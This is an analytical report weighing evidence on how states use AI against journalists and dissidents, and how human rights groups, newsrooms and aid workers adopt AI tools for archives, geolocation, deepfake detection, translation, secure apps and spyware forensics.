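Other examples show how easy it is to overstate AI's role. Progressive International's *Hybrid Repression* (2026) describes Rwandan officials using arrests, smear campaigns, financial inducements and AI-generated disinformation against journalists, and presents AI as one reason they go into exile. But the two journalists it profiles fled in 2013 and 2022, before most of today's generators existed. Harrison and Wisniak are more careful. They think it likely that a Chinese marketing firm used AI to build some of the 72 fake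 news sites in a network that attacked Adrian Zenz, a German researcher on Xinjiang, but they call this a hypothesis and say AI's part in such cases is often hard to establish.

### The same prompt, 57 views or 150,000

OpenAI's February report also describes a user linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X, who had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. Six X accounts each posted one. The most popular tweet got more than 150,000 views, from an account with over 600,000 followers, and the least popular got 57, from an account with 827. OpenAI concluded that the account's popularity probably mattered more than whether AI had written the text.

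OpenAI sells the tool, so it benefits if people believe that AI content makes little difference. It also chooses which cases to publish and can see how operators use its own models much better than how they use anyone else's. But view counts and follower numbers are public, and six tweets from one prompt make a fairer comparison than most.

OpenAI's commercial interest is more obvious in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026). One group of Chinese accounts had posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising electricity bills. OpenAI depends on data centres, so linking some of the opposition to Beijing suits the company. It acknowledges that the operators were exploiting genuine public concerns, and it found almost no engagement with their posts. ChatGPT also refused the same group's requests for personal attacks on Li Ying, a dissident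 known online as Teacher Li.

The operations that went further relied heavily on people. In October 2026 OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* on a fake research centre that Russians were running in Latin America. OpenAI rated it 5 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, the highest rating it had given to one it disrupted. Yet the Russians used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, and also to forge leaked documents. Local employees, who apparently had no idea they were working for Russians, produced much of the centre's published research, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). An Iranian operation in OpenAI's report got almost 100 articles published under the names of seven invented journalists, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops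 busted* (2026). Both operations got as far as they did by persuading an editor or a job applicant that the organisation was real.

A newer network reached a large audience without famous accounts. In *Stolen Faces*, Steel (2026) identified 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that took videos of real influencers, gave them AI voices and altered their lip movements to match new scripts about the trade war between the United States and Canada. Between August and early November, the accounts posted 3,201 videos, which got 22.1 million plays. A fabricated story about a 48-hour ultimatum from Donald Trump accounted for 5.1 million of those plays. The network had only about 30,000 TikTok followers in Canada and the United States, where most of its TikTok followers were, so TikTok's recommendation system probably supplied most of the audience, unless the operators bought the plays.

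This is the best evidence here that AI can help unknown accounts reach millions, but nobody knows who runs the network or why. Some accounts had Chinese-language settings or were registered in China, which is weak evidence of a state operation. The message was also inconsistent. The network had the same influencer say in one video that Canada's economy was collapsing and in another that Canada was building a future without the United States.

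### Variety, languages and video

In another paper called *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues explain why AI may be useful even when it fools nobody. They interviewed 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India. In Taiwan they interviewed defenders, such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials, and in India they also interviewed people who make political content, such as influencers and consultants.

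The defenders had expected many deepfakes but saw relatively few. One Indian consultant deliberately made a candidate's picture cartoonish so that viewers would know it was AI, because it conveyed the message just as well. Creators with reputations to protect worried about lawsuits and lost clients, so they often made their use of AI obvious. Foreign operators and people running anonymous accounts have much less reason to worry about either.

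AI was more useful for avoiding detection. Fact-checkers can spot a campaign when hundreds of accounts post the same sentence, so operators have a model write hundreds of versions. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* reports an experiment in which people were more likely to mistake varied posts for a real consensus than identical ones. An operation might therefore become more persuasive even if no single post does.

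Models also remove some of the mistakes that used to expose foreign operators. Taiwan uses traditional Chinese characters and mainland China uses simplified ones, and conversion errors were a common giveaway. Ethan Tu, who founded the Taiwanese forum PTT, became suspicious of accounts that argued in Chinese on PTT and also argued in fluent English about American affairs.

Campaigns can also tailor material to their audiences. Daepp and colleagues report that Indian creators adapted videos to viewers' caste and occupation, but the interviews can't show whether this changed anyone's vote. The researchers spoke mostly to experts, not audiences, and interviewed no creators in Taiwan, so their evidence on operators' methods there is second-hand. Wack and colleagues cite research that found limits to how well language models personalise political messages.

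### What would help the people under attack?

Rybar's tweets suggest that attention is harder to win than in the earlier example, where a group that triples its capacity gets almost three times its former share. A rights group with 800 followers could use AI to write ten times as many posts and still reach very few people, and it might annoy the followers it has. Unlike DC Weekly, it would also lose credibility if people noticed it was using AI. To answer propaganda, groups probably need larger audiences more than they need more text, so cautious groups lose little by refusing to compete on volume.

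AI can still help civil society groups with reach. Most of the fact-checkers in Daepp's study published written articles, while much of the propaganda had moved to short videos. A group could use AI to turn a finished correction into a subtitled video in four languages, with a speaker of each language checking it. It could also use a model to find fake networks. Steel's team traced the network it studied through matching formats, captions and typing errors, all in public posts, so this work needn't expose a witness.

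Platforms can do more than any group to remove such networks, but they do it unevenly. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, paid for fake comments on advertisements to see which platforms would stop them. TikTok blocked all of them, while Instagram let through more than three times as many as the researchers had expected. Yet only 4 per cent of the videos that Steel's network made from real creators' footage carried TikTok's AI label. Platforms also have to keep removing sites and accounts, since the operators of DC Weekly set up several similar sites soon after it was exposed.

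Stronger enforcement can also hurt dissidents. If the operators' claims are true, they got X to punish Hui Bo by triggering its rules against abuse. Platforms therefore need staff who can recognise mass false complaints and restore accounts quickly, as well as better detection software. Identity checks carry a similar risk. Indian fact-checkers saw use of a voice-cloning tool drop when its maker began charging a dollar a month, because payment tied users to their real names. That would also deter an activist who needed to disguise their voice.

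Little of this helps someone when the police have just visited their parents. New Lines Institute's *Silencing civil society* asks the UN and its member states to prioritise emergency funding for exiled activists' digital security training, legal and immigration help, and psychological support. The dissident contacted by fake immigration officials needed a lawyer and someone to check whether the officials were real.

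## Whether defenders lag behind, and whether caution is the reason

Gladstein's advice to "get serious" about AI makes sense only if activists could use more of it and are choosing not to. Most groups that answer surveys about AI already use it, though usually for small jobs. It is harder to tell whether they would do more if they worried less. The best place to start is CIVICUS's *AI and Civil Society* (2026), which includes a survey of the alliance's members.

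### What 293 groups do with AI

CIVICUS received 293 replies to a questionnaire it sent its members. It also interviewed seven experts and held a 90-minute focus group with eight organisations that use AI. Respondents included disability, climate and nutrition groups as well as rights monitors, so they only roughly represent people who confront a security service. Members with strong views for or against AI were probably more likely to reply.

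Of the 293 groups, 63 said they use no AI. More than half of the other 230 use it in very limited ways, mostly to help with research. Only 49 use it for a wide range of work, such as research, content, data analysis and fundraising. Just over half of the 230 use it to write content, collect data or do office work such as taking meeting notes.

Thirty-seven groups, or 13 per cent, have some experience building their own tools. One in Nigeria made a program that searches audit reports for signs of corruption and drafts petitions to the anti-corruption agencies. The Tunisian news outlet Nawaat built a searchable archive of more than 22 years of its journalism.

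### How much non-use can caution explain?

The 63 non-users make up 21.5 per cent of the sample, so caution can explain complete non-use in at most about a fifth of the groups. The true share is probably much smaller, because non-users most often cited a lack of money and technical skill. Slightly over a third cited human rights or ethical concerns. If CIVICUS means a third of the 63, as seems likely, that is about 22 groups, or 8 per cent of the sample. Some of those 22 probably also lacked money or skills and would not use AI even without these concerns.

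Caution can also limit how much groups use AI once they have adopted it. Nearly a third of all respondents, roughly 90 groups, named rights or ethical concerns among the obstacles to using AI effectively or at all. Excluding the 22 non-users leaves about 70 groups that use AI and feel held back. Caution therefore plays some part for three groups in ten, but how large a part is unknown, since a group could name several obstacles. It would be more revealing to ask groups whether they would put their case files into an AI tool if a donor paid for the tool and the training.

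The answers about money also need some discounting. *AI Adoption in NGOs* (Rotter and Bailkoski, 2025), a review of 65 studies, mentions scholars who think the free versions of AI tools may be enough for many NGOs. Several of CIVICUS's respondents seem to have had larger investments in mind. One wrote about buying AI infrastructure and specialised expertise, and another about hardware for building tools. Groups also have a reason to tell CIVICUS that they are short of money, because donors may read the results.

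So I think the answers about money better explain why few groups build tools than why 63 use none. A lack of time or know-how seems more likely to stop a group from using a chatbot. TechSoup, a non-profit that helps other non-profits with technology, surveyed groups in nine countries and found that the top barriers to digital participation included a lack of digital skills and technical support, as well as a lack of funding.

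### Worried, but using it anyway

Among CIVICUS's respondents, 60 per cent fear that AI will spread misinformation, 56 per cent worry about privacy and 44 per cent dislike depending on companies in rich countries. Yet of the 230 groups that use AI, only 38 per cent (about 87) clearly stated that they consider ethical and human rights risks and try to address them.

The other 143 or so did not clearly report any such measures, but they may still take some. A group that would never upload a witness's name may not think of that as a measure worth reporting. Still, CIVICUS itself concludes that groups are doing too little, and attributes this to their light use of AI and their lack of expertise.

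Earlier research on British grassroots groups and non-profits found the same mixture. In the Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Grassroots and non-profit perspectives on generative AI*, adoption was high, although 70 per cent were concerned about data privacy and security. One participant said they had "absolutely no thoughts as to how we need to control that".

AI use is even higher among aid workers. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) draws on a January survey of 1,729 self-selected respondents in more than 120 countries. About 95 per cent had used AI for work, but only 9 per cent said their organisation had widely integrated it, and 23 per cent said their organisation had a formal AI policy.

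About one in ten respondents worked for an organisation that does not intend to adopt AI. Fewer than 5 per cent of all respondents had never used AI for work, so at least half of those in such organisations must have used it. CIVICUS asked about organisations, not individual staff, so its 63 non-users may well include groups whose staff quietly use ChatGPT.

Formal caution seems to be more common in large organisations. In the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's survey, people in local organisations were the most likely to use AI every day, but only 13 per cent of them reported having an AI policy, compared with 31 per cent in international NGOs and 39 per cent in UN agencies. Half the respondents in sub-Saharan Africa used AI daily, compared with 39 per cent in Western Europe, though the European figure is based on only about 40 people. Most of the restrictive policies described earlier, such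 as those of the ICRC and AlgorithmWatch, come from organisations based in Europe. Advice to relax AI policies would do little to help local monitors that have none.

The advocates could fairly answer that by using AI they mean more than polishing emails. Fewer than one in ten of the aid workers used AI for coding, forecasting or satellite imagery. Thirty per cent said they used AI agents, but they may have counted chatbots that search the web. The lag is therefore mostly in demanding uses. Lack of skill limits those uses, but so does caution, because they often involve sensitive data or decisions about people, where the practitioners whom Ali and colleagues interviewed were most likely to restrict AI use. An average over all uses could hide this effect of caution.

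### Journalists outside the rich countries

Independent newsrooms show a similar gap between worry and practice. In late 2024, Radcliffe (2025) surveyed 221 journalists in more than 70 countries for the Thomson Reuters Foundation report *Journalism in the AI era*. All had taken the foundation's training, and Radcliffe notes that people who choose to answer a survey about AI tend to be interested in it. Of the respondents, 82 per cent used AI, and 53 per cent were very or extremely concerned about its effect on journalistic ethics.

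Only 5 per cent of the journalists said that their newsroom's leaders had banned or opposed AI, and nearly half described the leaders as neutral. Thirteen per cent had an official AI policy at work, though CNTI (2026), a research centre on news and technology, notes that this share has "almost certainly changed since then".

About 40 of the journalists did not use AI. Most cited a lack of knowledge or training, 47 per cent lacked access, and 45 per cent doubted its accuracy. Doubt about accuracy is a kind of caution, and about 18 people, or 8 per cent of the whole sample, cited it. The same share of CIVICUS's sample uses no AI and cites rights or ethics. The match is partly coincidence, since the questions differed, but few people in either survey rejected AI on principle.

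Some evidence points the other way. The main finding of a 2026 global study of newsrooms by the consultancy FT Strategies and the publishers' association WAN-IFRA was that cultural resistance hampers their use of AI (Press Gazette, *Cultural resistance hampers use of AI in newsrooms, new global survey finds*). In the same study, 45 per cent blamed unclear uses or direction, and 61 per cent of newsrooms offered no formal training in new skills.

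People may resist AI for several reasons, and protecting sources is only one of them. Rotter and Bailkoski found that NGO staff who resist AI often fear that it will replace them. A reporter who avoids AI to save a job may also protect sources, but better security would not persuade that reporter to use it. Resistance also does not always prevent adoption. Allen, Wasserman and Mbekela found in *Navigating risks and rewards* that journalists in South Africa already use AI widely, mostly with little or no formal training.

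### Estimates from 7.6 to 40 per cent

Academic research finds lower rates of adoption. In the studies that Rotter and Bailkoski reviewed, estimates of the share of NGOs using AI range from 7.6 per cent, in a study of ecological NGOs, to 40 per cent, in a survey in Zambia. The reviewed work goes back to 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so these figures almost certainly understate current use.

The review does support the idea that small groups lag. Large NGOs have their own IT systems, can hire specialists and find it easier to get donors to pay for AI projects. But only six of the 65 studies looked specifically at NGOs with fewer than 15 employees, and only two at low-income countries. Many monitors working under repressive governments are small, poor or both, so there is least research on the groups that matter most to this question.

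*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Adoption by Civil Society Organizations (CSOs) in Zambia*, a survey by the media development organisation Internews, covered 61 groups working on democracy, rights and governance in the spring of 2024. Forty-four per cent used AI, and 96 per cent of the non-users would consider it, so hardly any refused on principle.

In focus groups, non-users said they felt left behind, and most saw AI as more a necessity than a choice. Some resented this. One participant wanted groups to be free to choose their tools "without fear of being left behind or losing funding". The 44 per cent figure is two years old and out of date, but it shows that people can be eager for a technology and still not have it.

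### After the 2025 aid cuts

USAID, the American aid agency, paid for the Zambian survey. In early 2025 the Trump administration cut nearly all American foreign aid. It ended 97 per cent of USAID's awards for democracy and rights work, according to the Global Democracy Coalition's *When Aid Fades* (2025). Across all agencies, it cancelled more than 1,600 such grants, worth over $14 billion.

The election support organisation IFES sent a questionnaire to about 740 democracy groups that spring, and 125 replied. IFES's *Assessing the Impact of Foreign Aid Rollbacks on Civil Society* (2025) reports that 84 per cent had lost funding, 51 groups had laid off staff and 11 had stopped operating. Other groups that had closed presumably could not reply. An interviewee told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that some Russian and Iranian exile media lost their whole annual budget in a day.

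These losses could push groups towards AI or away from it. *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* calls AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity", because it offers efficiency to people with more work and less money. For Accountability Lab's *One Year On* (2026), researchers spoke to 22 leaders of local groups, several of which had shrunk to one person, usually the founder. A founder who has to write donor reports alone is likely to use a chatbot.

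The aid workers' survey fits this account. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, the share who used AI at least weekly rose by 4.6 percentage points to 75 per cent. The tools improved over the same months, so the cuts can't explain all of this rise. The share with training from their organisation rose by only 2.4 points, to 34 per cent, and the share with a formal policy rose by 1.5 points.

The aid cuts probably harmed careful AI use more than AI use in general. A free chatbot needs no budget, but a local model needs someone to install and maintain it. If that person was laid off, the group is left with a commercial chatbot or nothing. The cuts also affected digital security, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Foreign Aid Cuts Harm Human Rights Globally* (2026), which covers 16 countries.

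Training now also competes with emergencies for money. Front Line Defenders surveyed 60 organisations that help protect defenders at risk. Together they had lost more than €45 million a year in funding for direct protection, while 83 per cent reported more requests for emergency grants. It would be hard to justify spending the remaining money on an AI course.

Donors send mixed signals about AI. One of Accountability Lab's participants said that grants for democracy work had dried up and "Funding is shifting to climate change and technology." A group may therefore find it easier to get money for an AI tool than for a lawyer. But a Sri Lankan respondent told CIVICUS that funders tend to reject proposals when they recognise ChatGPT's wording, even when the ideas are the group's own. That group holds back because it fears how its donors will react, and encouragement from HRF won't remove that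 fear.

### Languages and blocked countries

Slightly over a third of CIVICUS's non-users said no model suited the languages and settings they work in, roughly as many as cited ethics. A South African group that documents oral languages has too little recorded material to train a model. Another group, which is building its own research system, finds that most tools cover Arabic and the Arabic-speaking region too thinly.

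Some groups also object to fixing the problem unpaid. A participant in Internews' focus groups complained that Zambians had to teach the machines "and we are doing it for free". A state that wants a model in a small language can commission one, as China is doing for Uyghur and Tibetan. A rights group usually has to wait for a company to see a market or a donor to take an interest, though Nuha, a Jordanian model that detects Arabic hate speech, is an exception.

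In some countries, civil society groups go without AI tools because of provider restrictions rather than caution. Anthropic's rules, for example, bar Iranian groups from using Claude. The security agencies that got around those rules had staff to do so, whereas a dissident who tries the same may lose the account in the middle of a project.

### Are states any faster?

Figures about states mostly cover what governments have bought or announced. The Human Rights Foundation writes of hundreds of millions of cameras in China, O Panóptico counts facial recognition projects in Brazil, and the United Arab Emirates has set a target for AI agents. None of these shows how much of the equipment works or how often officers use it.

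The figures for the two sides therefore can't be compared directly. A survey of defenders counts someone who once asked ChatGPT to tidy a paragraph as a user, but a count of contracts would miss a police officer who did the same. It would also miss the Chinese user in OpenAI's report who had ChatGPT polish status reports. Writing and editing are among the most common uses of AI by aid workers too.

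Two estimates of speed point to a lag. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese police bought more AI within months of unrest, while CANVAS estimates that activists are a year or more behind. But the purchases don't show how soon the police had working systems, and CANVAS has an interest in reporting a lag because it runs the training meant to close it.

A better comparison would measure the same work on both sides. Prosecutors in Anhui have reported how much time AI saves them on routine cases. Defence lawyers handling the same kinds of case could time themselves with and without a model, and both savings would at least be measured in hours per file.

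## What AI has done for defenders so far

Few defenders have measured what AI does for them, and nobody seems to have timed defence lawyers working with and without a model. The claim that AI meaningfully helps groups resist repression therefore rests on scattered cases, many described only by the tools' makers. AI might save a group time, let it do something it could not do before, or change what the state does. There is least evidence for the last of these, which people under threat care about most.

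### Searching archives

Mnemonic, a Berlin organisation that preserves footage of war crimes, runs a Yemeni archive that held about 5.9 billion video frames by 2020. Watching them all would take about 2,750 days without a break, or more than 30 years of ordinary working days. Mnemonic's partners trained software to look for one object, the BLU-63, a small bomb that cluster munitions scatter. They had few usable photographs of it, so they made artificial training images from a three-dimensional model. They estimated that the software could search the archive in about a month.

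A saving that large makes a new kind of search possible, because no group would pay someone to watch video for 30 years. But the figure is the project's own estimate. A person still has to check every clip the software flags, and the software can't tell who dropped the bomb.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used software to search more than 250,000 YouTube comments about the Rohingya, the Muslim minority whom Myanmar's army drove out in 2017. They were looking for comments that defended the Rohingya, though Cevallos describes the work as detecting hate speech. About one in ten comments in a random sample defended the Rohingya, compared with almost nine in ten of those the software picked, so someone looking for such comments would have far fewer to read. The study doesn't show that any Rohingya group benefited.

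There is less evidence on how AI has helped with testimony and case files, which take up much of a rights monitor's time. HURIDOCS has added machine learning to its database software to suggest document labels, which a person then confirms. Cevallos cites HURIDOCS as an example of AI organising, analysing and verifying evidence, but gives no figures for hours saved or mistakes made.

At a hackathon in January 2026, a team led by Anna Chekhovich, the Anti-Corruption Foundation's financial director, built an AI tool for investigators. It extracts people, companies, addresses and accounts from uploaded company registers, financial records and court filings in several languages, compares them with the foundation's earlier research and maps the connections. The only account of the tool is *Announcing the AI Hack for Freedom Hackathon Winners* (2026), published by the event's sponsor, the Human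 Rights Foundation, and it includes no test of accuracy. A missed connection would go unnoticed, and a false one between two people with the same name could smear someone. The Anti-Corruption Foundation could check for both errors by running the tool on documents from an investigation it has already finished.

### Working out where a video was filmed

A video of soldiers beating a prisoner is weak evidence if nobody knows where it was filmed. Investigators find the location by comparing details such as a road sign, a type of tree or the shape of a minaret with maps and satellite images, and the slow part is deciding where to look.

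Bellingcat, a group that investigates using publicly available material, has tested whether chatbots can help. The chatbots it tried in 2023 did badly and often invented details. In June 2025 it gave 25 of its staff's travel photographs to each of 20 models and scored how precisely each answer identified the location. The only models that beat Google Lens, an image search tool investigators already used, were a few of OpenAI's. Every model was sometimes completely wrong. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so the ranking is out of date.

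The models save time by supplying a first guess at where an image was taken. Checking a guess against satellite images takes an investigator a few minutes, and a correct one may save days, so even an unreliable model can be worth using. However, travel photographs are probably easier to locate than shaky footage of a bombed street, and Bellingcat's scores don't measure how many investigations went faster. A security service can use the same models to locate a dissident from a holiday picture.

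### Telling real recordings from fakes

WITNESS, a New York organisation that helps people film abuses, runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. Journalists and fact-checkers send in suspicious recordings, and WITNESS passes them to specialists in media forensics. The specialists examine the recordings themselves and run detection software trained to recognise traces that AI generators leave behind.

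In 2023 a minister in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu said that two leaked audio clips were AI fakes. In the clips, a voice like his accused people in his own party of corruption. The magazine Rest of World had the clips analysed with WITNESS's help. The specialists agreed that the second clip was authentic but reached no consensus on the first, which was of poor quality. WITNESS's service lets a small newsroom do an analysis it could not do alone. But human specialists did much of the work, and a detector alone might have misclassified the first clip with high confidence.

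WITNESS published its TRIED benchmark for detection tools in 2025. It is a set of criteria rather than a scored test like many AI benchmarks. The criteria include whether a detector works on the compressed files that people send each other, handles different languages and explains its result to someone who isn't an engineer. The benchmark helps a newsroom choose a tool but doesn't measure how often detectors catch fakes of activists. There is also no sign yet that better detection makes states produce fewer such fakes.

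### Translation without a provider

Google's TranslateGemma is a set of open-weight models that translate among 55 languages and can run locally, even during an internet shutdown. *HRF’s AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #6* (Human Rights Foundation, 2026) recommends them to activists who lack reliable translators. Online translation has been free for years, but these models add the ability to translate privately and offline. The newsletter describes their release but doesn't name a rights group that has used them or measure their mistakes.

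Many African languages still lack the recordings that speech software needs. Google has released WAXAL, a collection of thousands of hours of recorded and transcribed speech in 27 of them, including Wolof, Fon and Bambara, according to *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #8* (Human Rights Foundation, 2026). Developers can use it to build transcription tools, which monitors could one day use on interviews with villagers, but it won't save monitors any time until those tools are built.

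The Digital Security Helpline run by Access Now, an international digital rights group, shows how much demand there might be for translation. Its director, Mohammed Al-Maskati, described its work to Kriesel in *Digital Security for Dangerous Times*. His 25 staff speak more than ten languages and never put a request for help into an AI translator. If they can't read a message, they ask the sender to use another language or refer the case to a local organisation. At least six of the help desks they might have turned to closed after the American aid cuts. Al-Maskati objects that AI tools would expose people's information, but a translation model running on the helpline's own computers would not. The staff would still need someone who reads the language to catch mistakes, since a mistranslated instruction could leave an account open to the police.

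### Presenters who do not exist

After Venezuela's disputed presidential election in July 2024, the government arrested journalists as well as protesters. A group of Latin American media organisations responded by creating two AI-generated newsreaders, El Pana ("the mate") and La Chama ("the girl"). Reporters gathered the news, and the two figures, who told viewers they weren't real, read it on camera so no human presenter had to show their face.

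Cevallos writes that the AI presenters helped keep reporters safe. That is plausible, but he doesn't show how many reporters would otherwise have appeared on camera or what happened to them. A newspaper can protect its staff by leaving off their names, but television usually needs a face. AI made it possible to broadcast anonymously in a way that would previously have needed actors. The avatars don't seem to have stopped the arrests, and they didn't protect reporters who were identified through their phones or contacts.

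Activists from Rwanda have tried to turn the idea into something anyone can use. In May 2026 a team led by Anaïse Kanimba built Zuka, which gives a dissident an invented face, voice, name and life story for making videos. It publishes them through Nostr, a network of independent servers that needs no email address to join. Ross, who helped to build Zuka, says in *Building Zuka* that the team had a working prototype in 48 hours. Three days before they started, a Rwandan YouTuber with 60,000 followers had died in custody. Zuka hides how a speaker looks and sounds, but a detail in the script that only a few people know could still identify them. *Building Zuka* describes the prototype, not its use by people at risk.

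### Software built in a weekend

HRF sponsored the hackathon where Chekhovich's tool took third place. At the event in Austin, eight human rights defenders each led a team of developers using AI coding tools, and the teams built eight programs in 28 hours. The winning team, led by the journalist Anjan Sundaram, made Stringer Safety, an app for reporters in dangerous places. Reporters share their location and regular updates with trusted contacts, and can send them an alert with one tap. The app then uses an encrypted AI service to suggest what to do.

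According to the Human Rights Foundation, the developers planned to add end-to-end encrypted location sharing later, which would let only the sender and recipients see a location, not the company or volunteers running the server. The winning version therefore apparently lacked the protection that a reporter hiding from the police would need most. This is normal for a weekend's work, but a demonstration can look finished long before it is safe to use.

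The runner-up was Pathos, an app from the Venezuelan opposition leader Leopoldo López that pays people in bitcoin for reporting events. HRF calls it "proven effective" in Venezuela, where people earned money by sharing images of political prisoners. HRF doesn't say how many people took part or whether the app helped any prisoners.

According to the Human Rights Foundation's *Announcing the Winners of AI Hack for Freedom II* (2026), AI tools had improved enough by HRF's second hackathon, in Nashville in May, for the activists to write quite a bit of the code themselves. In January the judges had considered whether anyone outside a team used its tool. The published criteria for May replaced this with how well a team had integrated AI. HRF says little about whether people outside the teams use the winning tools. One winner, Roshan, can work offline and teaches Afghan girls whom the Taliban keep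 out of school. It was still being tested, but its leader, Roya Mahboob, was preparing to offer it to a network of 2,000 students.

The Human Rights Foundation's (HRF's) best evidence of people using an AI-built tool is Bitchat, an app developed outside the hackathons. Twitter co-founder Jack Dorsey wrote it with AI coding tools. It passes encrypted messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth, so it works without the internet. Before Uganda shut down the internet on the eve of its January 2026 election, the opposition candidate Bobi Wine urged people to install Bitchat, and HRF reports that hundreds of thousands did. Use also more than tripled in Iran during an internet shutdown there.

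Download counts don't measure how many messages got through, which depends on how many users are close together. AI probably made Bitchat quicker to write, but messaging without the internet was already possible. Protesters in Hong Kong used a similar Bluetooth app, Bridgefy, in 2019. Uganda still cut off the internet, although Bitchat may have made the shutdown less effective.

Building apps quickly can also make them less secure. Soon after Bitchat came out in July 2025, a researcher showed that an attacker could pose as one of a user's trusted contacts, and Dorsey added a warning that no outside expert had reviewed the app. HRF itself advises activists not to rely on AI to design or check security protections, and to have experienced developers review anything meant for dangerous places. If that review takes weeks, a group that builds an app in 28 hours still needs weeks to get it ready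 for use in those places.

Websites are a better fit, because a public page about political prisoners contains little secret information. The Human Rights Foundation's *Vibe coding for human rights* says that Dorsey and the foundation's technical lead, Justin Moon, built one for a human rights organisation in eight minutes using only their voices. Both are experienced programmers, so a beginner would probably take longer. But the activists in Togo who made Free-Togo, a site opposing the ruling Gnassingbé family, may not need to hire anyone to update it.

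### Finding spyware

Cevallos, like CANVAS, counts Signal and Amnesty International's Mobile Verification Toolkit (MVT) as AI, though neither uses it for the job he describes. Signal's encryption follows a fixed mathematical procedure that learns nothing from data and makes no predictions. (Signal's photo editor can find faces and blur them, which does involve machine learning, but this has nothing to do with how it protects messages.)

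The Mobile Verification Toolkit (MVT) works more like a search through a list. An investigator copies records from a phone with its owner's consent, including system logs, databases and the apps installed. MVT makes these records readable and compares them with a list of known traces. MVT's *Indicators of Compromise (IOCs)* lists the types of traces it can match, such as web addresses, file names, app identifiers and hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If a phone has connected to an address that a spyware company is known to use, MVT flags the connection.

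Describing MVT as AI gives activists the wrong idea of its weaknesses. It can't recognise spyware by its general behaviour, so it may miss anything that isn't on its list of known traces. Privacy Guides' *Device Integrity* warns that public lists can miss recent traces and give people a false sense of security, and that an innocent website visit may set off an alarm. The remedy is to ask a specialist lab with access to unpublished traces, rather than to buy an AI subscription.

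The tools are still central to this work. Amnesty International's *Strengthening the tools behind consensual forensics investigations* (2026) describes an outside review of MVT and AndroidQF, which collects data from Android phones. The reviewer, 0xche, called them the go-to open-source tools in the field but recommended improving their security, evidence handling and ease of use.

Somebody has to discover new spyware before its traces can go on a list. In November 2026 Osservatorio Nessuno's *UltraMob* (2026) described previously unknown spyware that targeted phone users in Italy. The campaign used web addresses that imitated mobile operators such as Vodafone and TIM. The group analysed the Android and iPhone versions, the second of which was still in Apple's App Store when the group found it, and traced part of the network to a little-known Italian company, Robco SpA. In October 2026 the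 Citizen Lab's *Targeting Democracy* (2026) reported that Pegasus spyware had infected the phone of Vladan Đokić, the rector of the University of Belgrade and a supporter of Serbia's student protests. The Serbian SHARE Foundation worked with the lab on the case.

AI could plausibly speed up this kind of investigation, because a model can explain thousands of lines of unfamiliar code while an analyst checks the parts that matter. But it's hard to find a published case that measures the time saved, or one in which AI found spyware on a defender's phone that existing methods had missed. Access Now's helpline investigates spyware without putting any casework into AI. Al-Maskati told Kriesel that NGOs now need to invest more in people than in technology. One of his most useful tips is to restart a phone twice a day, because some government spyware is stored only in temporary memory and has to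 infect the phone again after a restart.

### Finding flaws in software

Spyware often enters a phone or computer through a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. AI has made such flaws much easier to find. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their software first. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) notes that the model also turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks.

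Mozilla then released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws Mythos had found. That was roughly four times as many as Mozilla normally fixes in a year, according to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter. The fixes probably help some human rights defenders, because many of them hide what they read and where they are with Tor Browser, which is built on Firefox's code.

For comparison, a team of five senior auditors from the security firm 7ASecurity spent 22.85 working days checking Tor's own software in the summer of 2025. The Tor Project says they found six vulnerabilities and suggested eleven ways to strengthen the code. Mythos found about 45 times as many vulnerabilities in Firefox, partly because Firefox is far larger and earlier audits had already removed many of Tor's flaws. Even so, the gap suggests that a model could help small projects that can rarely afford a team like that.

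By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update said that checking, reporting and fixing them had become the slow part. Fixes could limit what states can do by closing the ways in and making spyware more expensive to build, but nobody has shown this yet. They also wouldn't stop a campaign like UltraMob's, which relied on tricking people with fake messages.

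### Who got the restricted model

Anthropic named eleven outside partners when it launched Project Glasswing, none of them a human rights group. Ten were companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and the other was the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

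In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says they include non-profits, but describes these as maintainers of code that many others depend on. It estimates that for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. A human rights monitor with twenty staff and 5,000 witness statements would rank very low by that measure, even if a breach could get some of the witnesses killed. Anthropic declined to name the new partners, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so a rights group may have been among them.

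Access has since widened but remains awkward for the people who examine defenders' phones. Anyone can use Anthropic's ordinary models to look for flaws in their own code, but Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* warns that safety filters may interrupt malware analysis, which is what spyware labs do. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for looser filters and a newer Mythos model. Independent researchers qualify only for the lowest of three access levels, and the American government helps review applications for the highest.

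Some of the programme's conditions suit defenders badly. Anthropic considers the legal environment an applicant works in and the risk that someone could force the applicant to share its access. This is a sensible precaution against a security service taking over an account, but it also counts against a lab in a repressive state. By default Anthropic keeps data from the programme to look for misuse, which Access Now wouldn't accept for its cases. An organisation also needs separate approval to work on other people's systems, and this requirement would probably apply to a helpline that examines activists' phones.

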